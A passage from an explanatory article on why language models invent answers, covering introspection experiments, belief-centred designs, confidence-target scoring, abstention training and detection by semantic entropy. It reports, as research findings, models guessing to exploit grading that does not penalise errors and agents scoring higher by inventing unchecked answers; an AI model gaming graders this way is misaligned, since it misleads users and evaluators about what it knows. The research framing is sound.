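One sentence in the prompt removed most of the errors, which it couldn't have done if the models had no concept of belief. The size of the improvement is less certain because the right answer to every question was "yes", so an instruction that merely made the models answer "yes" more often would also have raised their scores. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models.

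The study matters in settings such as therapy, where a clinician may need to record a patient's false belief before correcting it. It has less bearing on invented answers, because the belief questions concern the user or a third person. A model could get them all right and still make up a date for Kalai's birthday. The models also erred in a different way, by correcting falsehoods too readily.

### Reports about a model's own state

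To apply the concept of knowledge to itself, a model would have to report something true about its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, the first author of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, tested whether models can do this. He recorded Claude's internal activity as it prepared to talk about a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the resulting pattern to the model's activity in a different conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one.

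At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It reported the injection before it had written anything related to the word, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 replies in 50 suggested that it had noticed the injection.

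Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant to invented answers. He put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for that word earlier in the conversation, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Its answer depended on its internal state, as a genuine report should, but it also made up a reason for having said the word.

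*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism behind such reports in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some features produce a default answer of "no", and others suppress them when the model's activity looks disturbed. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's default of abstaining. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model family, the ability to tell the difference appeared only when developers trained the model on preferences. Removing the direction associated with refusals from the Gemma chat model raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Post-training therefore seems both to create the ability and to suppress much of it.

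It is less clear what the models are detecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials that left the model's activity unchanged but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with a particular concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced the basic result, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, they couldn't tell these trials from those with a real injection. They may only have been detecting that something was unusual, which doesn't require having a concept of what caused it.

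In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested what a model needs in order to report correctly on its own activity. They disturbed OLMo 3 32B's activity for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. At the strongest setting, the released base model was right 89.6 per cent of the time and a linear probe 99.1 per cent. The probe did almost as well very early in pretraining, when the model was still guessing. Even in a network with random weights, a probe found the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent by chance. The disturbance is so easy to detect that a model could report it without any general ability to inspect its own workings.

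Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test in which models predict whether they are relying more on what they remember or on a conflicting claim in the prompt. This test is much closer to asking a model what it knows. Models chose the correct category out of three 42 to 54 per cent of the time, but a classifier that received only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was correct 50 to 57 per cent of the time. A model could therefore answer correctly from general facts about the names, such as how common they are, without examining its own internal state.

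*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged self-access, meaning knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. In the best positive example it gives, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In a negative example, models' judgements about grammar matched their own computed probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

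Even a reliable detector of injected thoughts might not help much with birthdays, because an injection adds something to the model's activity, whereas a model that has never learned a date would have to detect that something is missing. The familiarity signals inside models are more relevant, but they can be strong even when the model lacks the particular fact, as in the Karpathy example. Singh and colleagues cite research showing that people's sense of what they remember can also come from cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself.

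### When knowledge doesn't guide behaviour

Broersen (2025) takes a more pessimistic view in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, arguing that no amount of knowledge would make a difference, because what a chatbot can correctly state never forms the basis of what it does. For example, a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know, and then make an illegal move in the middle of a decent game. Broersen thinks hallucinations have the same cause, because the content of what a chatbot writes doesn't limit how it continues. He also thinks more training will hide the disconnect but can't remove it.

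Broersen's main argument is a thought experiment in which developers train a model on chess books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would learn to recite the wrong rules and play by the right ones, and nothing in its training would penalise the contradiction. Broersen concludes that token prediction provides no mechanism to connect the rules a model states with the moves it makes. He thinks that if the two agree in today's models, it is because the people who wrote the training text acted on what they knew.

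The thought experiment shows that training can leave knowledge and behaviour unconnected, but not that it always does. When rules and games agree, a model that used the rules could predict the games better, so training somewhat favours connecting them. There is also direct evidence that knowledge and behaviour are sometimes connected. When DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word before counting its letters, the letters it has written down help determine the count. When Beckmann and colleagues changed the taxi's position on a model's internal map, the model chose different turns.

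Broersen's account of hallucination also fits poorly with his own definitions. He treats what a chatbot asserts as its knowledge, for practical purposes, and says that truth-telling is therefore the one behaviour that can't differ from its knowledge. By those definitions, the answer "15 June" is a false item of "knowledge" rather than behaviour that departs from knowledge, and the simpler explanation is that the model never learned the date. A disconnect between knowledge and behaviour better describes potemkins, and models that name Einstein despite having the fact that rules him out.

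### Systems built around concepts or beliefs

If ordinary language models don't reliably connect what they know to what they say, developers could try a different design. Four proposed designs center on concepts or explicit beliefs, though those words mean quite different things across the proposals.

In Meta's Large Concept Model, published in December 2024, a "concept" is roughly a sentence. *The Future of AI* (2025), a review, describes the model's three parts. An encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, a core model predicts the next list, and a decoder turns that list back into text. The encoder handles more than 200 written languages and produces similar lists for sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language.

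A model that predicts whole sentences would reply "I don't know" when that was a likely next sentence, much as an ordinary language model does. Nothing in the design checks whether the model has the fact. Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining doesn't depend on writing one token at a time, so predicting whole sentences doesn't obviously avoid the problem. "He was born on 15 June" and "He was born on 16 June" mean nearly the same thing, so the lists of numbers that represent them may well be harder to tell apart than the tokens "15" and "16".

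Meta's researchers built versions with up to 7 billion parameters and tested them mainly on summarising text and expanding summaries. In *SONAR-LLM*, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) later built smaller models, with 39 million to 1.3 billion parameters, that predict in the same space but learn from the tokens the decoder produces. They report competitive text quality. Neither project was designed to measure abstention.

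Cyc is much older and takes the opposite approach. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984, and its staff wrote millions of common-sense facts and rules in a formal language. A program called an inference engine derives what follows from them. In 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining Cyc with language models, so that Cyc could reject a model's false statements and show the reasoning behind its own answers. Cyc is what Broersen calls a knowledge-based system, one designed so that its behaviour depends on stored knowledge.

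Cyc can abstain when it finds no argument for any answer. Checking for an argument takes conceptual knowledge when the question is whether a person can attend a meeting after their death, but for Kalai's birthday it only takes a search that finds no entry. Cyc would decline to give the birthday for the same reason as Kalai and colleagues' database program, and a search of a telephone directory could come up empty in the same way without any grasp of concepts. Cyc also covers less than a language model, because people can't write down everything that a model absorbs from text. A system combining the two would still let an invented birthday pass if it rejected only the statements that Cyc could disprove, and it would lose most of what makes language models useful if it rejected everything that Cyc couldn't confirm. Cyc exists and has had commercial users, but the 2023 paper sets out a plan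 for the combination and doesn't measure how many false statements it would prevent.

Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the British company Aligned AI, works on what a system should do when a learned concept could extend to new cases in more than one way. He calls this concept extrapolation. Suppose every smiling face in a set of training pictures has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every sad face has "SAD". A classifier could learn to sort the pictures by expression or by writing, and nothing in the training pictures shows which was intended. For a smiling face marked "SAD", the two rules would give different answers. A system that had kept both rules could report the ambiguity and ask a person.

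This is the most direct attempt to build a system that recognises when a question falls outside what it has grasped. Aligned AI has tested it on pictures like these and on a video game in which a coin's usual location changes. In 2023 the company reported that its agent reached the coin more often than a standard one. Those results concern labels and goals, not factual statements. Keeping several hypotheses would still help with a birthday the system doesn't know, because 366 of them would fit the data and they would all disagree. But the system would then abstain because of the disagreement, and wouldn't need to understand birthdays.

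Scientist AI, a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would put a probability on every such hypothesis. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes one component that generates theories that might explain the observations, and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Bengio's main aim is to build an AI without goals of its own, but honest probabilities are central to the plan.

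*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI system would learn from text without simply imitating it. The system would first convert the text into records of who said what, such as "this web page claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon". TheTRUTH of "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" would be treated as a separate unknown, and the system would estimate its probability from everything else it had learned. The system could then give an often repeated myth a low probability, because it would only have to explain why people repeat the myth.

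For Kalai's birthday, Scientist AI would consider 366 statements, one for each date. If its data contained nothing relevant, each should get a probability of about 1 in 366. Scientist AI would report that probability, whereas a base model prints a date. Ordinary software around the system could turn a low probability into "I don't know". The design also has an output called "noprediction". Under the rule Bengio and colleagues spell out for it, the system withholds an answer if the danger of answering seems to exceed the danger of not answering by too much. They also mention abstaining under great uncertainty, but in less detail.

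Under their definition of honesty, an honest system can still be wrong if its data or starting assumptions are bad. They argue that, with enough computation, it would hardly ever be confident when the evidence didn't justify it. This argument assumes, among other things, that statements about facts will explain the records better than imitation does. Much of the approach also depends on converting text into records of claims, and they list the requirements for that step but provide no finished method.

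Nobody has yet published measurements of how often a working Scientist AI states falsehoods or abstains. In July 2026, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero (2026), announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero needs to train and evaluate the core components at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic Canadian essay. These products will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems, so the first results may not show how the design handles a question like when Kalai's birthday is.

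## Scoring and training that reward honest uncertainty

Scientist AI would be a new kind of system. A more modest proposal is to keep ordinary language models but change how developers score them, so that a made-up date for Kalai's birthday scores lower than "I don't know." Developers can use this scoring to compare finished models, train new ones, or both.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose attaching a confidence target, t, to every question in a test. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a chance q of being right, then:

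Expected score for answering = q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when q is greater than t. The table shows this calculation for a model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer.

| Confidence target | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
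| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

A target of 0 is binary grading, and a target of 0.5 gives the same penalty as AA-Omniscience's net score. For a target of 0.75, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the correct value is 0.75 divided by 0.25, or 3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, uses 3. In a real test, a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two-thirds, so a model that was 70 per cent sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, even though it had been told to abstain below 75 per cent.

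Examiners have long taken marks off for wrong answers, as in India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. AI researchers have also penalised errors, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold included in the question itself, for example in a final sentence that also gives the points for each kind of reply.

One reason is that nobody can settle on a single right penalty for wrong answers. A wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but the *Nature* paper calls this ranking vague because it gives no numbers. If the penalty is hidden, the tester's choice of number largely decides which model wins. A model that usually guesses when unsure beats one that usually abstains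 at a target of 0, and may well lose to it at 0.9. If the question states the target, a single model can guess more at low targets and abstain more at high ones, and so come first at every target. Even an arbitrary or random target then makes a fair test, because it shows whether the model can adjust.

A stated confidence target also lets testers check calibration without asking the model to put a number on its confidence. They can ask the same questions at several targets and check, for example, whether at least three-quarters of the answers it gives at 0.75 are right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Variations in wording, such as "15 June" and "June 15th", can split the probability of one claim, but they don't affect this test because it depends only on whether the model answers and whether the answer is right.

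The proposal's weakness is that people using a chatbot almost never state a threshold, as the *Nature* paper concedes. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing in ordinary conversation.

### Telling leading models the rule

Kalai and colleagues used the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA to test how four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, respond to a stated scoring rule. In one condition the prompt contained only the question, and in another it also offered partial credit for abstaining. Half credit gives the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for errors, and the table shows the average score per question on that scale.

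| Score with a penalty of 1 | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when they had the rule, without any extra training. They also abstained more as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model's score was negative, so a program that always said "I don't know" would have beaten all of them. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right less than three-quarters of the time when it answered.

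The results for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggest that most of its abstentions were sensible at a target of 0.5. Without the rule, it got 37 per cent of the questions right, and its score of 0.07 implies that it got about 30 per cent wrong and left a third unanswered. When the prompt told it to make its best guess every time, it got 46 per cent right. If its other answers stayed roughly the same, only about a quarter of the extra guesses were correct. Those guesses would still raise its score on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

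The experiment mainly tested which kind of grading would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method asked each model twice and abstained if the two answers conflicted. Under ordinary accuracy grading, it lowered all four models' scores, Grok 4's from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. With the rule stated, it raised all four scores at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, however, the researchers used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so that result is less impressive.

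Stating the rule also reversed the order of OpenAI's two small models from 2025, so that GPT-5-thinking-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

If a model stated its confidence reliably, each reader could set their own threshold for trusting its answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, were the first to train a model to do this. They trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each paired with the model's own answer and a confidence equal to its accuracy on questions of that type. This label was rough, since it could teach the model to doubt that 10 × 10 = 100 because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

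On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, GPT-3's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 34 for the probability it computed for its answer. On multiplication and division, the average gap was 19 points for stated confidence and 9 for the computed probability. Giving every answer the same fixed confidence would have produced a gap of 8.5 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model stayed moderately calibrated on new kinds of question, which seems generous for multiplication and division. They add that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be a more principled method.

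A proper scoring rule is a score that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The best-known example, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting and uses the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added it to the usual binary reward:

Reward = r − (c − r)²

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. For an answer with a chance q of being right, the average works out as:

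Expected reward = q² − (c − q)²

The second term costs nothing if the model states its true chance of being right, and more the further it strays in either direction. The first term grows with q, so the model still does best by choosing its likeliest answer. For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
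|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

With binary rewards alone, all four rows would average 0.6 and the model would have no reason to prefer one over another.

Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. The logarithmic score, which has no lower limit, adds ln c to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that honestly states 60 per cent confidence would average about −0.07, but it would earn exactly 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. The Brier score has a similar flaw if developers use it without the reward for being right. A model can then get a perfect score by giving nonsense answers and saying it has no confidence in them.

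Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. The last two columns show averages for six other tests, on subjects from trivia to graduate-level science.

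| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| After binary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| After the combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for binary rewards are what one would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. It was right 63 per cent of the time, so constant certainty would leave a gap of 37 points between confidence and accuracy. The combined reward removed nearly all of that gap while reducing accuracy by less than a point. A model could also achieve a calibration error of 0.03 by stating 62 per cent confidence after every answer, but the model trained with the combined reward gave confidence scores that helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50 after binary rewards, though 0.69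 still leaves many errors with high confidence.

An error of 0.21 on the other tests means that the stated confidence was typically off by about 20 percentage points, too much for anyone setting a threshold for medical questions. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers to one question. In a second experiment on mathematics, they first had the model imitate 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty. Its calibration error on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy on them dropped from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. The method also makes replies longer, because the model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. On HotpotQA, replies averaged 249 tokens instead of 92. Leaving out the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens and raised the calibration error only to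 0.09.

The reward includes no option to abstain, so somebody still has to choose the confidence below which "I don't know" replaces the answer.

### Training a model to follow a target

A model trained on confidence targets would make that choice itself. Wu and colleagues tried this in 2025, putting a random target in each question and using the matching penalty in the reward, but their model abstained about equally often whatever the target. They blamed the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once, while other researchers suspected that no single model had the capacity to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) instead traced the failure to the training software.

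Wu and colleagues trained on groups of replies. Their software subtracted the group's average reward from each reward, then divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four of eight replies are wrong and the other four are abstentions, which score 0. At a target of 0.5, a wrong answer scores −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. At 0.9, a wrong answer scores −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. After the division, wrong answers get −1 and abstentions +1 in both cases, so the model cannot learn that errors are penalized more heavily at 0.9. The size of the penalty can affect training only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare.

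He and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company ByteDance, removed the division. The large penalties on questions with high targets could then dominate training, so the researchers multiplied all the rewards at a given target by (1 − t)ᵇ and gradually raised b from 0 to 1. When b reaches 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. This scaling leaves the break-even point at t. In their tests, the abstention rate swung sharply during training when b was fixed at 0, and the model never learned to tell the targets apart when b was fixed at 1.

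This scaled score is closely related to the one Damani and colleagues used. A model that states 60 per cent in effect answers at every target below 0.6 and abstains at every target above it. Twice its average scaled score over all targets is 0.84 if the answer is right and −0.36 if it is wrong, the same values as in the table above. He and colleagues prove that the two scores match in this way for any stated confidence. A reward for accurate confidence therefore prepares a model for every target at once, whereas He and colleagues train it on one target at a time.

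They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, and tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19 to 49 per cent of the questions, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, which is still too low for a target of 0.9. The target had little effect on the other methods they tested. The training only slightly reduced the smaller model's general ability. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4 per cent right, compared with 58.2 per cent for one trained on binary rewards.

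Much of the success was in mathematics. He and colleagues calculated how far the accuracy of each model's answers fell short of a target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the larger model's shortfall was zero, compared with 0.22 after binary rewards. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts, its shortfall was 0.368, compared with 0.372 after binary rewards. The worst possible shortfall, with every answer wrong, is 0.45, so only about one in ten of the answers it gave can have been right. The model did abstain more on these questions, which cut its losses by more than half, but always abstaining would have been better still.

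He and colleagues suggest that the method worked worst on questions like the one about Kalai's birthday because the model lacked the facts needed to answer them. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that recognised its gaps would answer the few questions it knew and abstain on the rest. The training data may matter as much. They consisted of mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions, so the model had no practice in judging whether it remembered an isolated fact.

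The larger model scored better overall than a model of the same size trained with Damani and colleagues' reward (0.261 against 0.236 per question), but the smaller one scored slightly worse than its counterpart. The new method does allow finer control. The model trained to state its confidence used only steps of 10 per cent, so it could not be adjusted between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, while the model trained with the new method responded to changes of 0.01.

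### What abstention training costs

Developers can also use words instead of numbers to teach a model to abstain. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked early Llama models every question in a training set and compared the replies with the correct answers. They then fine-tuned the models on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. On three collections of unanswerable questions, the retrained models declined to answer 87 to 99 per cent of the time, while models with ordinary fine-tuning declined at most 35 per cent of the time.

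Those refusal rates look excellent, but testing on unanswerable questions can't measure how many good answers the training suppressed. On ParaRel factual questions about new subjects, the 13-billion-parameter model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones much more reliably than an ordinarily fine-tuned model did, but the 7-billion-parameter model did so less reliably. The method also labels each question after a single attempt, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

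Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, report figures that show what a model loses by abstaining. They gave models five Wikipedia passages with each question, and the passages did not always contain the answer. During training, the reward for abstaining depended on how well the model's other replies to the same question had turned out. If the model attempted the question six times and was right once, the method calculated a 94 per cent probability that its accuracy was below one half, and abstaining earned 0.44 points. If it was right five times out of six, abstaining lost 0.44. A right answer earned at least 0.5, and a wrong one lost between 1 and 1.5. The loss was largest when the model's computed probability for the wrong answer was high.

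The next table, calculated from the published percentages, compares five versions of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions. TruthRL is an earlier method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The last two columns show how each version would have scored at two confidence targets, although no prompt mentioned a target.

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
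|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 27.5 | 36.6 | 36.0 | −9.1 | −82.3 |
| R-Tuning | 22.3 | 14.0 | 63.7 | 8.3 | −19.8 |
| Binary rewards | 49.5 | 50.5 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −101.9 |
| TruthRL | 33.7 | 19.4 | 46.9 | 14.3 | −24.5 |
| CalibraRL | 26.5 | 12.1 | 61.4 | 14.4 | −9.8 |

CalibraRL gave 38 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than binary rewards, but also 23 fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If errors carry no penalty, binary rewards easily score best. At a target of 0.5, CalibraRL and TruthRL score about the same. At 0.75, CalibraRL is clearly the best of the five, though a program that never answered would beat them all. The table illustrates why Kalai and colleagues want the target stated, since the choice of penalty changes which method scores best.

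The model could have given many of the lost answers. Before designing the reward, the CalibraRL team sampled more replies to questions the original Llama model had abstained on. The model usually did badly, but it was right more than half the time on some questions and nearly every time on a few.

The new reward also brought the model's computed probabilities closer to its accuracy. Across two models and three sets of questions, average calibration error fell by 31 per cent, although for Llama on Natural Questions it was still 0.19. Removing either of the reward's two new parts lowered the accuracy of Llama's answers by less than 2 points on average. Starting from a model already trained with R-Tuning made the results worse. The training carried over unevenly to other question sets. When tested on HotpotQA, a model trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, gave slightly more wrong answers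 than right ones, while one trained on HotpotQA itself gave more right than wrong.

Rewarding abstention can lead a model to abstain too often. If every reply in a question's group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so a model that has begun to abstain everywhere may not recover. To prevent this, *To Answer or to Abstain*, which trains models that search for their answers, rewards abstention more on questions that the model usually gets wrong. It also subtracts a penalty that it adjusts during training to keep the model from collapsing into one kind of reply.

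Most of these reinforcement-learning experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 30 billion. The leading commercial models are presumably far bigger, and their developers may already use similar rewards. Google sharply cut its models' hallucination rates during 2026, which shows that some kind of abstention training works at that scale. The same trade-off seems to apply, since Gemini 4 Carbon did not fully answer roughly a third or more of the questions on AA-Omniscience.

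### Hedging and what readers want

A model might hedge every answer to avoid penalties. The reward that Damani and colleagues used discourages this because it penalises too little confidence as well as too much. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always says "50 per cent" loses about 0.2 points per answer compared with one that says "95 per cent". Confidence targets handle hedging less well because they score responses only as right, wrong or abstentions. "Sometime in autumn" may be true and more useful than "I don't know", but a test that asks for a date has no obvious way to score it. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are incomplete. They also point out that exact confidence figures can sound absurd in conversation, such as a model saying it is 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday.

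Users may not want honest uncertainty. In the preference data from 2024, raters marked down hedged replies, so training on such ratings works against any reward for abstaining. Someone who gets "I don't know" to six questions out of ten may switch to another chatbot. The training studies measured accuracy and calibration but not whether people liked the results, so it's hard to say how many abstentions users would put up with.

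Professional users seem to have different priorities. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* cites studies by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, that found hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs legal professionals preferred. Unlike raters who see only the reply, lawyers can check a document against its sources, and they may be held responsible for its mistakes. If this explains the difference, developers could get better preference data by paying people who can verify what they read.

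### How far grading has changed

Harvey's findings have already changed one benchmark. Harvey LAB-AA gives AI agents 120 legal tasks across 24 practice areas, each with a list of criteria. For example, an agent may have to review a company's contracts before a takeover and write a report for the deal team. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, the main score was the share of tasks in which the work met every criterion, so a report could pass with an invented clause if no criterion covered it. Version 1.1 checks all the work against the source documents. Any material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for the task to zero.

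The table shows results from early December 2026 for five models on their highest settings.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (OpenAI) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

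Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but came tenth, probably because of its hallucination rate. Losing rank this way gives developers a commercial motive to reduce hallucinations, which accuracy scores don't provide. Unlike AA-Omniscience, this benchmark gives models the documents to work from, so many of these errors are presumably misreadings rather than guesses about facts a model never learned.

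Elsewhere the change has been slower. AA-Omniscience doesn't give models a numerical target, and avoiding hallucination carries only a small weight in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Kalai and colleagues proposed something more ambitious, which was to add such targets to the mainstream tests that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. This was still only a suggestion in their April 2026 *Nature* paper.

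Even the new legal score doesn't reward honest uncertainty directly. A report that says "the documents don't settle this point" will probably fail the criterion for that point, and one failed criterion is enough to lose the task. An invented answer also loses the task if the judges catch it, but it may pass if they don't, so an agent can still score higher by guessing. Artificial Analysis publishes a second measure that is closer to what Kalai and colleagues had in mind. It allows one or two missed criteria but gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, so an agent that admits a gap can score higher than one that invents an answer.

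## Catching guesses by sampling, checking and searching

People who use a model can't change how its developer rewarded it, but they can test an answer before relying on it. The easiest test is to ask the question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing, because a model that had learned the date would have repeated it.

### Measuring how far the answers scatter

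Semantic entropy turns this test into a number. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to find what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that the model may well give a different one next time. The method works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question ten times. It picks its tokens by weighted lottery, so the answers can differ.
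2. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. The share of answers in each group, p, goes into a formula:

Semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Suppose the question is what the capital of France is, and the ten answers are a mix of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". They all mean the same thing, so they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0.

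Now suppose a model gives ten answers about Kalai's birthday. Three say 15 June in various wordings, two say 7 March, and the other five each give a different date. The entropy is

−(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.32 + 1.15 = 1.83

The highest possible value for ten answers is ln 10, or 2.30, when no two agree. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides by this maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, which here would be 0.80. A system could replace the answer with "I don't know" whenever the score is above a cut-off.

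Grouping by meaning matters because a model can consistently give the same answer in different words. If the ten Paris answers came in three wordings, used five, three and two times, applying the same formula to the wordings would give 1.03, a false alarm. But grouping can fail. When a Llama model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

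Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about four times in five. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, entropy over wordings 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity 0.687. The classifier did even worse on kinds of question it hadn't been trained on, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

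They also adapted it to longer text. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but not much else about them online, and the researchers split these into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers treated a claim as suspect if the new answers didn't match it. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

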